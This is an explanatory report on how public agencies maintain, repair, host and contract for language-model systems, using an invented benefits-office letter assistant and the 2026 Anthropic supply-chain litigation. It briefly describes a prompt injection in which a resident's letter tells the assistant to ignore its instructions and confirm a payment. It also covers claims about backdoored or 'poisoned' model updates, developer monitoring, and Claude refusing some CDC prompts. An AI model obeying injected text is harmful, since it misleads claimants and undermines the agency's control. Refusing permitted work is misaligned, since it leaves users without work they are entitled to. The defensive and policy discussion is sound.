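# Maintaining and repairing AI systems that governments buy

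## What an agency buys and what can change in it

Public agencies use artificial intelligence to sort applications, answer residents' questions, summarise case files and draft letters. Many of the newer systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time using billions of numbers that a company set during training. Few governments train such models. Most buy access to one, often inside software that a second company wrote, and then have to keep the system working for years. That means noticing when it starts giving wrong answers, working out why, correcting it, and replacing the model when its developer withdraws it.

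Agencies have long depended on software companies for repairs, but they are less used to the usual arrangement with AI, in which the company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it while the agency is using it. Nobody, including the company, can repair a model by correcting a faulty line of code.

The fullest figures on how much public-sector AI comes from outside government cover US federal agencies, which must list their AI uses in a public inventory each year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 3,611 entries in the 2025 edition. Among the entries that had to state who developed the system, 37.3% listed contractors or vendors, 34.1% the agency's own staff and 26.1% a combination, so outside companies were involved in developing about 63% of these systems. *From the firm- to the application-level*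 (2026) reports almost the same split (37%, 36% and 27%), but based only on the 44% of records in which agencies stated who developed the system.

Both counts probably understate the dependence. Common uses of off-the-shelf AI products are listed in a separate file, in which Das and colleagues note that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. That file has no questions about the data behind these uses or who oversees them. An agency whose staff built their own software around a commercial model could also fairly describe the result as built in-house.

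Canada's federal register has more in-house systems (43.3%) than vendor-built ones (38.1%), 46 of which come from Microsoft, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to build their own AI. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have even less capacity. At the state level, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, some running for a decade or more, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

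Agencies also get AI they did not ask for. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes vendors introducing AI to agencies that had not required it (*Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements*, 2026). City staff told Johnson and colleagues that AI features had appeared in office software they already used, and that they could not easily switch those features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

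### Inside one system

In an invented example, a state benefits office gets 40,000 letters a month, and an AI assistant drafts replies that caseworkers check and send. Four organisations are involved in each draft. A developer trained the underlying model. A cloud host runs it (some developers do this themselves). An integrator, the contractor the office hired, built the assistant around the model. The office sets the rules and signs the letters. Its only contract is with the integrator, so the integrator is its supplier and the office has no direct claim on the developer.

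For example, a woman writes to the office to ask why her housing payment has fallen. The integrator's code scans the letter, pulls the relevant regulations and her case notes from the office's files, and adds standing instructions called the system prompt ("reply in plain English, cite the rule, never promise a payment date"). It sends all of this over the network to the host. A safety filter screens it, the model drafts a reply, and a filter screens the draft. The code then inserts the draft into the office's template and sends it to a caseworker's queue. A change at any of these steps can change the reply she receives.

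| Layer | Who normally controls it | What a change does to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Developer | Any draft may differ, in wording or in substance |
| Snapshot or alias (the version that answers) | Developer issues versions; integrator picks the name its code calls | All drafts switch to another model at once |
| Safety filters | Cloud host or developer, with some customer settings | Some letters come back with no draft |
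| System prompt | Integrator, ideally with the office's approval | Tone and standard content shift everywhere |
| Retrieved documents | Office writes them; integrator runs the search | Drafts cite a different rule |
| Integrator's code | Integrator | Wrong dates, missing pages, letters in the wrong queue |
| Agency settings | Office | Different letters get drafts, or get less checking |
| Policy rules | Legislature and office | Drafts go out of date until someone updates the layers above |

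The top three rows need more explanation because the office cannot see what happens inside them. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the developer can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one version whose weights never change, and that an updated version will get a new ID. Some of its earlier models also have shorter aliases that move to newer snapshots. OpenAI has an alias called chat-latest, and its *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each time, OpenAI recommended its other models for live services. If an integrator ignored that advice and used the alias, the office would have had four changes of model in five months and would hardly know, because only the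 developer's change log would have recorded them.

The defence is pinning, which means requiring that calls go to one named snapshot until the agency agrees to a change. On Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, the customer can set each deployment to move when a new default version appears, move when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. In the benefits office, the person who chose the upgrade setting probably works for the integrator.

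Pinning a model version does not stop other parts of the service from changing. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next fragment from the model's probabilities) can all change while the model ID stays the same. It considers such changes the most likely cause when a stable model starts behaving differently. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing both, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An office that sent scanned letters to either model would have had poor readings and then better ones under the same model name. The repair helped, but the office would not have tested it before it took effect.

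Filters are the layer that agencies are most likely to forget. By default, Microsoft applies content filters, blocks listed terms and automatically rewrites prompts. The filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other things. Customers can configure them but must apply for modified filtering, and Microsoft has a separate form for government customers. Some people who write to a benefits office mention violent partners or suicidal thoughts, and a filter tuned for the general public could block these letters, which most need a careful answer. Monitoring by the developer can have a similar effect. Since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has run checks on some agent work, meaning tasks in which the model takes several steps by itself, and these checks can halt a conversation for review.

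The remaining layers are closer to the agency's own work, and mistakes there are easier to make. The system prompt is written in ordinary English, so anyone with access can edit it, and one added sentence applies to all 40,000 letters. Control of retrieval is split between the office, which uploads the documents, and the integrator, which runs the search. If the office uploads a new housing regulation and nobody removes the old one, the search may pick either. Policy is not software, but a change in policy can make the assistant's drafts wrong. When the legislature raises an income limit, nothing in the assistant changes, so every draft that mentions the limit is wrong from the day the law takes effect.

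### Why a model cannot be patched like code

When such a system goes wrong, diagnosing means finding which layer caused the fault. Patching means changing that layer to stop the fault without affecting anything else. Rolling back means returning the live system to an earlier version.

All three work well on the integrator's code. If letters show the wrong date, a programmer can reproduce the error, find and correct the faulty line, and run the old tests to check that nothing else changed. In the meantime, the programmer can restore the previous version.

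A model has no such line, because its knowledge of housing rules, if it has any, is spread across weights that also produce its grammar, arithmetic and tone. The developer can train it further on corrected examples, but changing these shared weights can also alter answers on subjects the developer didn't mean to change. Researchers can edit single facts directly in the weights, but this too can have side effects, and only someone who has the weights can do it.

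The integrator can instead add an instruction, but this has a similar problem because the model processes the instruction with every letter. Suppose drafts keep leaving out the deadline for appeals, and the integrator adds "always state the appeal deadline". The deadline now appears in refusals, as intended, but it may also appear in letters telling people that their claim succeeded, which will confuse some of them and lead them to call the agency.

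Developers acknowledge that retraining can have side effects. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a 2023 statement in which the company said that most of its measures had improved in a new version but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". OpenAI gave this as its reason for letting customers pin a model version. The statement is three years old and is not a measurement, so it shows that side effects happen but not how often.

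An agency can roll back a hosted model, one that runs on the supplier's computers, only if the host still offers the old snapshot. Microsoft keeps the previous major version until its retirement date, but it says its government clouds typically support one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. If a fault in the new version took six weeks to show up in appeals, the old version would no longer be available.

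### Four kinds of failure

A caseworker usually sees the same thing, a bad letter, but the causes differ, and each may need a different company or office to address it.

An ordinary bug is a mistake in conventional software. For example, the integrator ships an update that swaps day and month, and a claimant whose appeal deadline is 4 March misses it because her letter gives 3 April. The integrator can find and fix the bug in an afternoon, but someone at the office still has to trace everyone who received a wrong date.

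A regression is something the old version did correctly and the new version does wrong. Suppose the integrator moves the assistant to a newer snapshot and the drafts read better. The old version always explained how to appeal when the office refused an emergency payment, but the new one leaves this out of about one refusal in ten. No error message appears, and because the letters are otherwise good, caseworkers may well check them less carefully. The office can go back to the old snapshot if it still exists, or try a new instruction, but only the developer can change the model.

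Drift is a fall in performance that happens because the incoming cases have changed while the model has not. For example, a car plant closes in the spring, and the office starts hearing from laid-off workers who have both severance pay and part-time delivery income, a combination that hardly appeared in the letters it used for testing. Drafts about countable income are now wrong more often than they were in winter. Rolling back to the earlier version would not help. The office and the integrator can do most of the repair themselves with better documents, new test letters and a rule that sends such cases directly to a person.

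Retirement is the date after which a supplier no longer serves a snapshot. Suppose the integrator refused automatic upgrades, and the employee who received the warning emails has since left. When the snapshot is retired, the host returns errors instead of drafts, and caseworkers have to handle about 1,900 letters a day by hand. If the integrator had allowed automatic upgrades, the drafts would have kept coming, but from a model that nobody at the office had tried, which might have caused a regression. In August 2026 OpenAI gave six months' warning that it would shut down four transcription models. Notice can also be short, because Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if it finds a security or compliance problem.

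### Who answers for the letter

The woman with the reduced housing payment has rights against the state. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this to welfare benefits. Before cutting them off, an agency had to give notice with its reasons and a chance to contest them. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the amount of process depend on what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Under administrative law, courts can also set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate support in the record. A clumsy letter breaks none of these rules, but a notice that gives the wrong reason for a cut, or the wrong deadline, may well do so, whichever layer produced the error.

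An agency keeps the duty when it buys the software from someone else. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret formula in decisions about dismissing teachers, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go forward because they had no way to check the scores. The judge also observed that the company could keep its trade secrets and that the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy. Under that remedy, the district could lose its system, but the company would lose at most a customer.

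Maintenance is hard because the agency answers to the people affected, while the developer often holds the only means of repair. The civil-liberties groups EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice write in *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024) that federal agencies frequently depend on reports and updates that vendors choose to issue, and that contracts restrict how and when agencies can deal with errors themselves. These groups are advocates, but the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed were not, and they described much the same thing. Vendors refused to give them model weights and training data, and in some cases refused to let them opt out of new AI features. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Some experiences were better. For example, a drone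 company was frank about its system's limits, which helped a city avoid using it in places where it performed badly.

Agencies and vendors also do not agree on who should monitor a system for problems. Staff in one city had to create their own measures for a gunshot-detection system because the vendor did not supply evaluations or advice on how to do them. Other employees told the same researchers that this was the vendor's job. Records that would help diagnose problems are also limited. Only 17.2% of entries in the 2024 federal inventory reported complete documentation, and Das and colleagues found that the 2025 edition had dropped the question.

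Central repair has the advantage of reaching every customer at once. OpenAI's fix for its image bug reached even agencies with no engineer who could have found the bug. A state benefits office with its own copy of the weights would still need people able to retrain a model, and most offices have none. But the developer may have no reason to fix a problem that matters to an agency. If the new snapshot omits appeal rights from one refusal in ten but does better on nearly everything else its customers want, the developer may reasonably leave it alone. The office cannot ignore the problem, because it has to defend each of those refusals at a hearing, and it has no contract with the developer, which could explain the omission.

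## Who can inspect, change and restore the model under each hosting arrangement

Whose computers the model runs on largely determines how much of the benefits office's assistant anyone can inspect or repair. The office has four options. It can share a hosted model with the developer's other customers, or use one in a part of the cloud the host reserves for governments. It can obtain a copy to run on a network the developer cannot reach. Or it can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, though the developer may withhold the training data and code.

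### A shared hosted model

In the running example, the office's letters go to the same model as requests from banks and students. The integrator can log each letter, the prompt and the draft. The host keeps its own record of requests, and the developer may screen them for misuse. The office can read the integrator's logs if its contract gives it access, but it will rarely see the host's or the developer's records. When the system returns no draft, a caseworker may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked the letter or the model refused. Only the developer can change the weights.

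In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because of a safeguard built for the general public. The CDC needed the developer's help to get past it. According to the company's account in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model for its work. The judge found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

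Sharing a model helps most with security, because the host or the developer can fix a flaw in the software that serves the model, or block a trick that gets past its safety training, without the office's help. But the office can't control when changes are made, and it can restore an old snapshot only until the retirement date.

The office can stop the assistant by telling the integrator to stop sending letters. The host can stop it by suspending the account, and the developer by retiring the model. A public body that provides the model to other agencies can also stop it. On 27 February 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration told agencies that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform.

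The office needs an employee who receives the change notices, keeps a set of test letters and has the authority to refuse a new version, but it needs no special hardware. This is probably a part-time job, and many offices have nobody assigned to it.

### A hosted model in a government cloud

Large cloud companies run separate regions for government customers, with stricter rules about which staff may access the machines and where the data may go. State agencies can often buy services in these regions. The federal government certifies such services, and in June 2025 it authorised Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified work.

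Certification of this kind concerns how well the host protects data, so the office's letters are safer from outsiders and from the host's own staff. It does not let the office inspect the weights, and it does not ensure that drafts cite the right rule. The host still runs the model and the developer still trains it, so who can inspect, change and restore it is mostly the same as for a shared model.

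An office that uses a separate government cloud region may be less able to return to old versions of a model, given the short overlap between versions in Microsoft's government clouds. New versions and fixes can also arrive later than they do for commercial customers, because the host has to clear them for the region first. An office that moves there for privacy should find out beforehand how long it would be able to return to an earlier snapshot.

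A developer may also train a separate version for government. Anthropic, for example, made the Claude Gov models for national-security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and Claude Gov can handle it better. A separate version can prevent the sort of trouble the CDC had, but it has far fewer users, so fewer people find and report its faults.

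### A copy on an isolated network

Military and intelligence agencies keep some systems on networks that outside companies cannot reach. The developer hands over a copy of the model, and the agency or a contractor installs it on the network.

The best-documented example is Claude at the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War. The Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies the model, and that it cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the installed model or shut it down. The government offered no evidence against this account and relied on Ramasamy's description of testing for its own case.

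Nobody can patch such a copy like an ordinary program. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Before the replacement, cloud providers and the Department each test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to questions and feedback.

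The Department's model stays the same until the Department approves another, and it can keep the old version for as long as its licence and its contractor allow. It still depends on contractors to supply the platforms and maintain much of the software around the model. It also has to pay for secure servers, administrators with security clearances and a testing staff. A state benefits office would probably struggle to get this arrangement, since a developer that keeps its weights secret has little reason to ship a copy to a small customer.

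### An open-weight model the agency runs

An agency that downloads an open-weight model can store the weights and run the same version ten years later, provided it still has machines and software that can load them. No company can retire that copy. An engineer can roll back to the previous version in minutes if its file is still on the server. The agency can read every log, and its engineers can retrain the model on corrected letters, though retraining always risks side effects.

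The hardware needed depends on the size of the model and the workload. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are common in data centres, so the office would need at least two for the weights, and more for the letters in progress. A model with a trillion weights would need thirteen such chips even at one byte per weight. The benefits office's 40,000 letters a month come to about four a minute in working hours. If each draft took 30 seconds, the machine would be writing about two letters at a time. One well-equipped server could probably handle this workload, with a second for breakdowns and for testing new versions.

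Finding the people is harder. Someone has to install security fixes for the operating system and for the software that serves the model, because there is no host to do it. Some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when a program loads them, so someone also has to check where the file came from. Attackers can also target the model itself, for example with a letter containing a line that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and confirm a payment. Hosted services often have filters for such attacks, and their operators keep improving them. An office with its own model would have to choose a filter, install it and keep it current. It would need about two engineers at minimum, so that one can go on holiday, and would also want a caseworker who can judge whether the drafts are right.

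An office cannot tell from a model's weights alone why it gives a particular answer. If the model keeps giving an income limit from several years ago, and the developer never published its training data, the office cannot look up where the number came from. The developer may not be obliged to fix the error. If the developer fixes it in the next release, the office would have to test that release and, if it had retrained the old version on its own letters, retrain the new one as well.

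The argument for open weights is strongest where the task is stable and the office does not need the best model available. Drafting benefits letters may well be such a task. The argument against them is that many offices lack the skills to run a model reliably. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not build their own AI, which takes some of the same skills. Most offices would end up paying an integrator to run the model. They would still be better placed than with a closed model, because a second contractor could take over the same weights if the first one failed, provided the office also had the integrator's code, the system prompt and any retrained weights.

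| | Shared hosted model | Hosted model in a government cloud | Copy on an isolated network | Open-weight model the agency runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs | Integrator and host, sometimes the developer; agency if its contract allows | The same, with tighter limits on the host's staff | Agency and the contractor running the platform | Agency |
| Who can change the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer, by supplying a whole new model | Agency |
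| Who fixes security faults | Host and developer | Host and developer, sometimes later | Agency or contractor for the servers; developer for the model, through a replacement | Agency |
| How long an old version lasts | Until retirement | Until retirement, sometimes with only a short overlap | As long as the licence and the contractor allow | As long as the agency keeps the file and can run it |
| Who can switch it off | Agency, integrator, host or developer | Agency, integrator, host or developer | Agency or contractor | Agency |
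| Staff and hardware | Part-time owner; no hardware | Part-time owner; no hardware; security approvals | Secure servers, cleared administrators, testers | One or two servers with suitable chips, at least two engineers, a caseworker to judge drafts |

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

Anthropic and the Department of Defense have spent much of 2026 arguing in court about isolated copies of models and what a developer can still do to a model after handing it over.

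US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When it passed, he declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

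Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the Department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

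Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in the Northern District of California. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and ended in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

In April the D.C. Circuit asked the parties to address whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. In its brief of 22 April, Anthropic said that once Claude was running in the Department's secure systems, the company had no access to it, could not see how anyone used it, and had no technical means to change it, turn it off or introduce vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it also had no technical way to enforce the ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which was only a contract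 term. It conceded that before deployment it could influence how its models behaved, and added that the government tests each model before approving it.

These statements came from a company with a great deal to lose, but they held up well. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's file that explained, even in general terms, how a backdoor would work. The government also stopped pressing the point. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer the Department's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that its true concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, not that it had real-time access.

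### Restrictions that come with the model

The government's argument that a developer can build its preferences into a model before installation, and so needs no access afterwards, was stronger than its argument about a remote switch. Anthropic openly builds its preferences into Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the company has made Claude unable to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Claude's refusal of the CDC's prompts was probably one of those occasions.

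At a hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the worry was about the current model or the one the Department would need three months later, which would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Whichever developer it buys from, an agency can freeze the version it has, but to get a better one it has to accept whatever the developer trained into it.

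Anthropic answered that the Department tests every new version before using it. Testing is good at catching restrictions that show up in ordinary work, such as a refusal to summarise intelligence reports. It is weaker against behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because testers can try only a sample of the prompts that users will send. At a hearing before Judge Lin on 30 July, which Lawfare covered live, the government raised the possibility that a company could build in guardrails without disclosing them. But Judge Lin pointed out that the government's file did not discuss its own testing, or why that testing would miss hidden biases.

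### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The statute in the case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a company from national-security systems. Congress defined the relevant risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this definition as aimed at hidden attacks and found that an open disagreement about contract terms was nothing like one.

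She accepted that a vendor could slip something harmful into an update. But many of the Department's software suppliers could do that, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. She found that the government's remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, rested on the company's public criticism. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process. The Department had also skipped steps that the statute and its own rules required, including a reasoned look at less drastic measures. She stressed that the Department could still buy its AI from someone else.

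The judge vacated one designation. Her ruling left the other in place, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out a few days later in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. That designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which is broader than the older law. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function, at any stage from design to maintenance or retirement. The older law lists maintenance but not retirement.

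Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that no bad motive was necessary, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not need to find a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and the Department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also thought Hegseth could make a clean break instead of studying every use of Claude by every contractor. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

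The two courts also disagreed about an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Judge Lin noted that the executive did nothing to stop it, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. In the view of the majority in Washington, the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

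Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", must mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive, and that a company openly enforcing its terms had not done that. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts differed less on the technical question than their rulings suggest. Neither relied on a remote switch in its reasoning, and both recognised that a developer controls what goes into the next version. They disagreed about how the government may respond to that control, and much of that disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

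Under the majority's reading, another federal supplier that trains a new version of its model to refuse some task, and says so, might now count as manipulating the product if an agency head decides that national security is at stake. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the definition and left contractors less certain where they stood. By contrast, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had backed the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A state benefits office can use neither statute, so if it dislikes what a developer has trained into a new version, it can rely only on its contract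 and its choice of supplier.

Either case may continue. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Former national-security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit before she gave final judgment. Unless a court intervenes, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stays in force.

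### What the developer can no longer see

The limits on Anthropic's access that cleared it of having a remote switch also prevent it from looking after its product. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. The Department wants this arrangement, but it means that nobody at Anthropic will notice when something goes wrong.

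Suppose Claude Gov began refusing a kind of request that military analysts need. If the CDC had a similar problem, Anthropic could work on it with its partners once it heard about it. On an isolated network, Anthropic would depend on an analyst to report the refusals. The analyst might not be allowed to share the prompts that caused them, so Anthropic might have to reproduce the fault from a description. If changing the instructions did not help, the repair would require a new model and another round of testing.

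Ramasamy also declared that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers about Claude's performance. That may well be true, and it fits the praise that Department officials gave the model. But Anthropic cannot see prompts or answers, so it has little besides feedback to go on and would not learn of faults that users put up with or never notice.

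Michael worried that the model might degrade if Anthropic changed it by adding new data. Ramasamy answered that an installed model is static and cannot degrade or change by itself. Its performance can still fall through drift. A copy installed in March 2025 has no training data about later events, so its answers about a new weapon or a new government will get worse unless someone supplies current documents.

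The benefits office would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it ran a copy that its supplier could not reach. The laid-off car workers' letters would cause as many errors in an isolated assistant as in a hosted one, and no outside company would see the errors. Caseworkers would have to spot them, keep examples and report them to someone able to act.

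## The model-change terms in United States federal contracts

The benefits office has a contract only with its integrator, so any right to a warning before its model changes has to come from that contract. The US federal government has had standard wording for such a right since 19 October 2026, in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies and runs catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts that they order from, added the clause to its rules for buying systems that use a large language model. Much of the clause protects government data, but it also covers notice of changes, time to try a replacement model, the government's rights to test and suspend a system, and the contractor's duty to bind its own suppliers.

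### The White House instructions behind the clause

GSA was carrying out instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies spend and buy. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the first draft to OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, which told agencies what terms to include in their AI contracts. Under M-25-22, a vendor may not train its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. Agencies should also be able to monitor a system's performance throughout the contract, and to move their data and models elsewhere so that they don't depend on one vendor. OMB wanted vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to products agencies already had. OMB left the wording of these terms to the agencies.

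OMB followed this in December 2025 with M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Agencies that buy language models must require the models to follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. They must also get the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document describing the model and its testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

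For maintenance, the documents and the reporting channel probably matter more than the principles. An updated card with each new snapshot would give the office's testers a starting point. A caseworker who sees a false income limit in a draft could plausibly report it as a failure of truth-seeking. But OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not companies, and an integrator has to give the office only what their contract requires. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies to comply with M-26-04, and GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March.

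### Which contracts carry the clause

GSA issued the final wording as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its published regulations for a whole class of contracts before formally amending them. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), by Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, explains how these deviations work. Contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, may use the new wording immediately and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date. They may add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something of value in return. A federal agency that signed a three-year contract last spring may therefore have to give the contractor something for the new terms or wait until the contract is renewed.

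The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA has promised a public comment period before writing it into the regulation. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Will reported that GSA had set no dates for that process.

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, such as a chatbot, an agent or a document tool, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause drops out of the contract if the contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems. It would clearly cover a federal version of the letter assistant, but not a chatbot that an integrator's programmer uses to help write the assistant's code, as long as the chatbot is not part of what the government gets.

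Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, click-through agreements and other contractor policies. This matters because a software company's standard terms often let it change its product whenever it likes. But the override applies only between the government and the contractor. If the developer's terms with the integrator allow changes without notice, the integrator is still bound by them unless it renegotiates them.

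GSA's deviation covers GSA's own contracts and buying offices, so a department that buys AI on a contract it wrote itself does not get the clause automatically. The same is true of state offices, although they can order technology from GSA's main catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "Government" to include any entity authorised to buy through GSA, which would have given a state office ordering from the catalogue the same rights as a federal agency. A state office ordering from the catalogue now should get written confirmation that it can enforce the terms. One that buys elsewhere could ask its integrator to accept a copy of the clause.

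### Time to try the successor

The main maintenance term is in paragraph (i), which *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) summarises for private buyers. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. This access period is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

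Overlap is valuable because a tester can send the same letter to both models and compare the drafts. If the old snapshot explains how to appeal in every refusal and the new one leaves this out of one in ten, a few hundred test letters will show it. Without the overlap, the office would be comparing new drafts with its caseworkers' memory of old ones. (A later section covers how to choose and score the letters.)

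Fifteen calendar days contain only about eleven working days. Developers also choose their own version numbers, so a small change in the number can come with a large change in behaviour. The office would do better to agree with its integrator on which changes count as major, such as any move to a snapshot with different weights.

An integrator that calls the model through an alias will struggle to meet this term, because its calls stop reaching the old snapshot as soon as the developer moves the alias. The integrator could provide an overlap only if the developer still offered both snapshots under their own names.

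"Reasonable efforts" is the weakest part of the term. Zava would not read it as a guarantee of access, which seems right. If the integrator asks the developer to keep the old snapshot for another month and the developer refuses, the integrator has probably done enough, so the office gets no overlap and has no claim for breach. The term would have more force if the developer offered both versions and the integrator never set up a test copy, because the office could argue that a few hours' work was well within reasonable efforts.

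### When another company retires the model

Paragraph (i) has a separate rule for the most common arrangement, in which the contractor does not control the model. If a third party decides to retire the model, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. American courts disagree about whether "best efforts" demands more than "reasonable efforts". The bigger difference is that this rule does not require the contractor to aim for 30 days.

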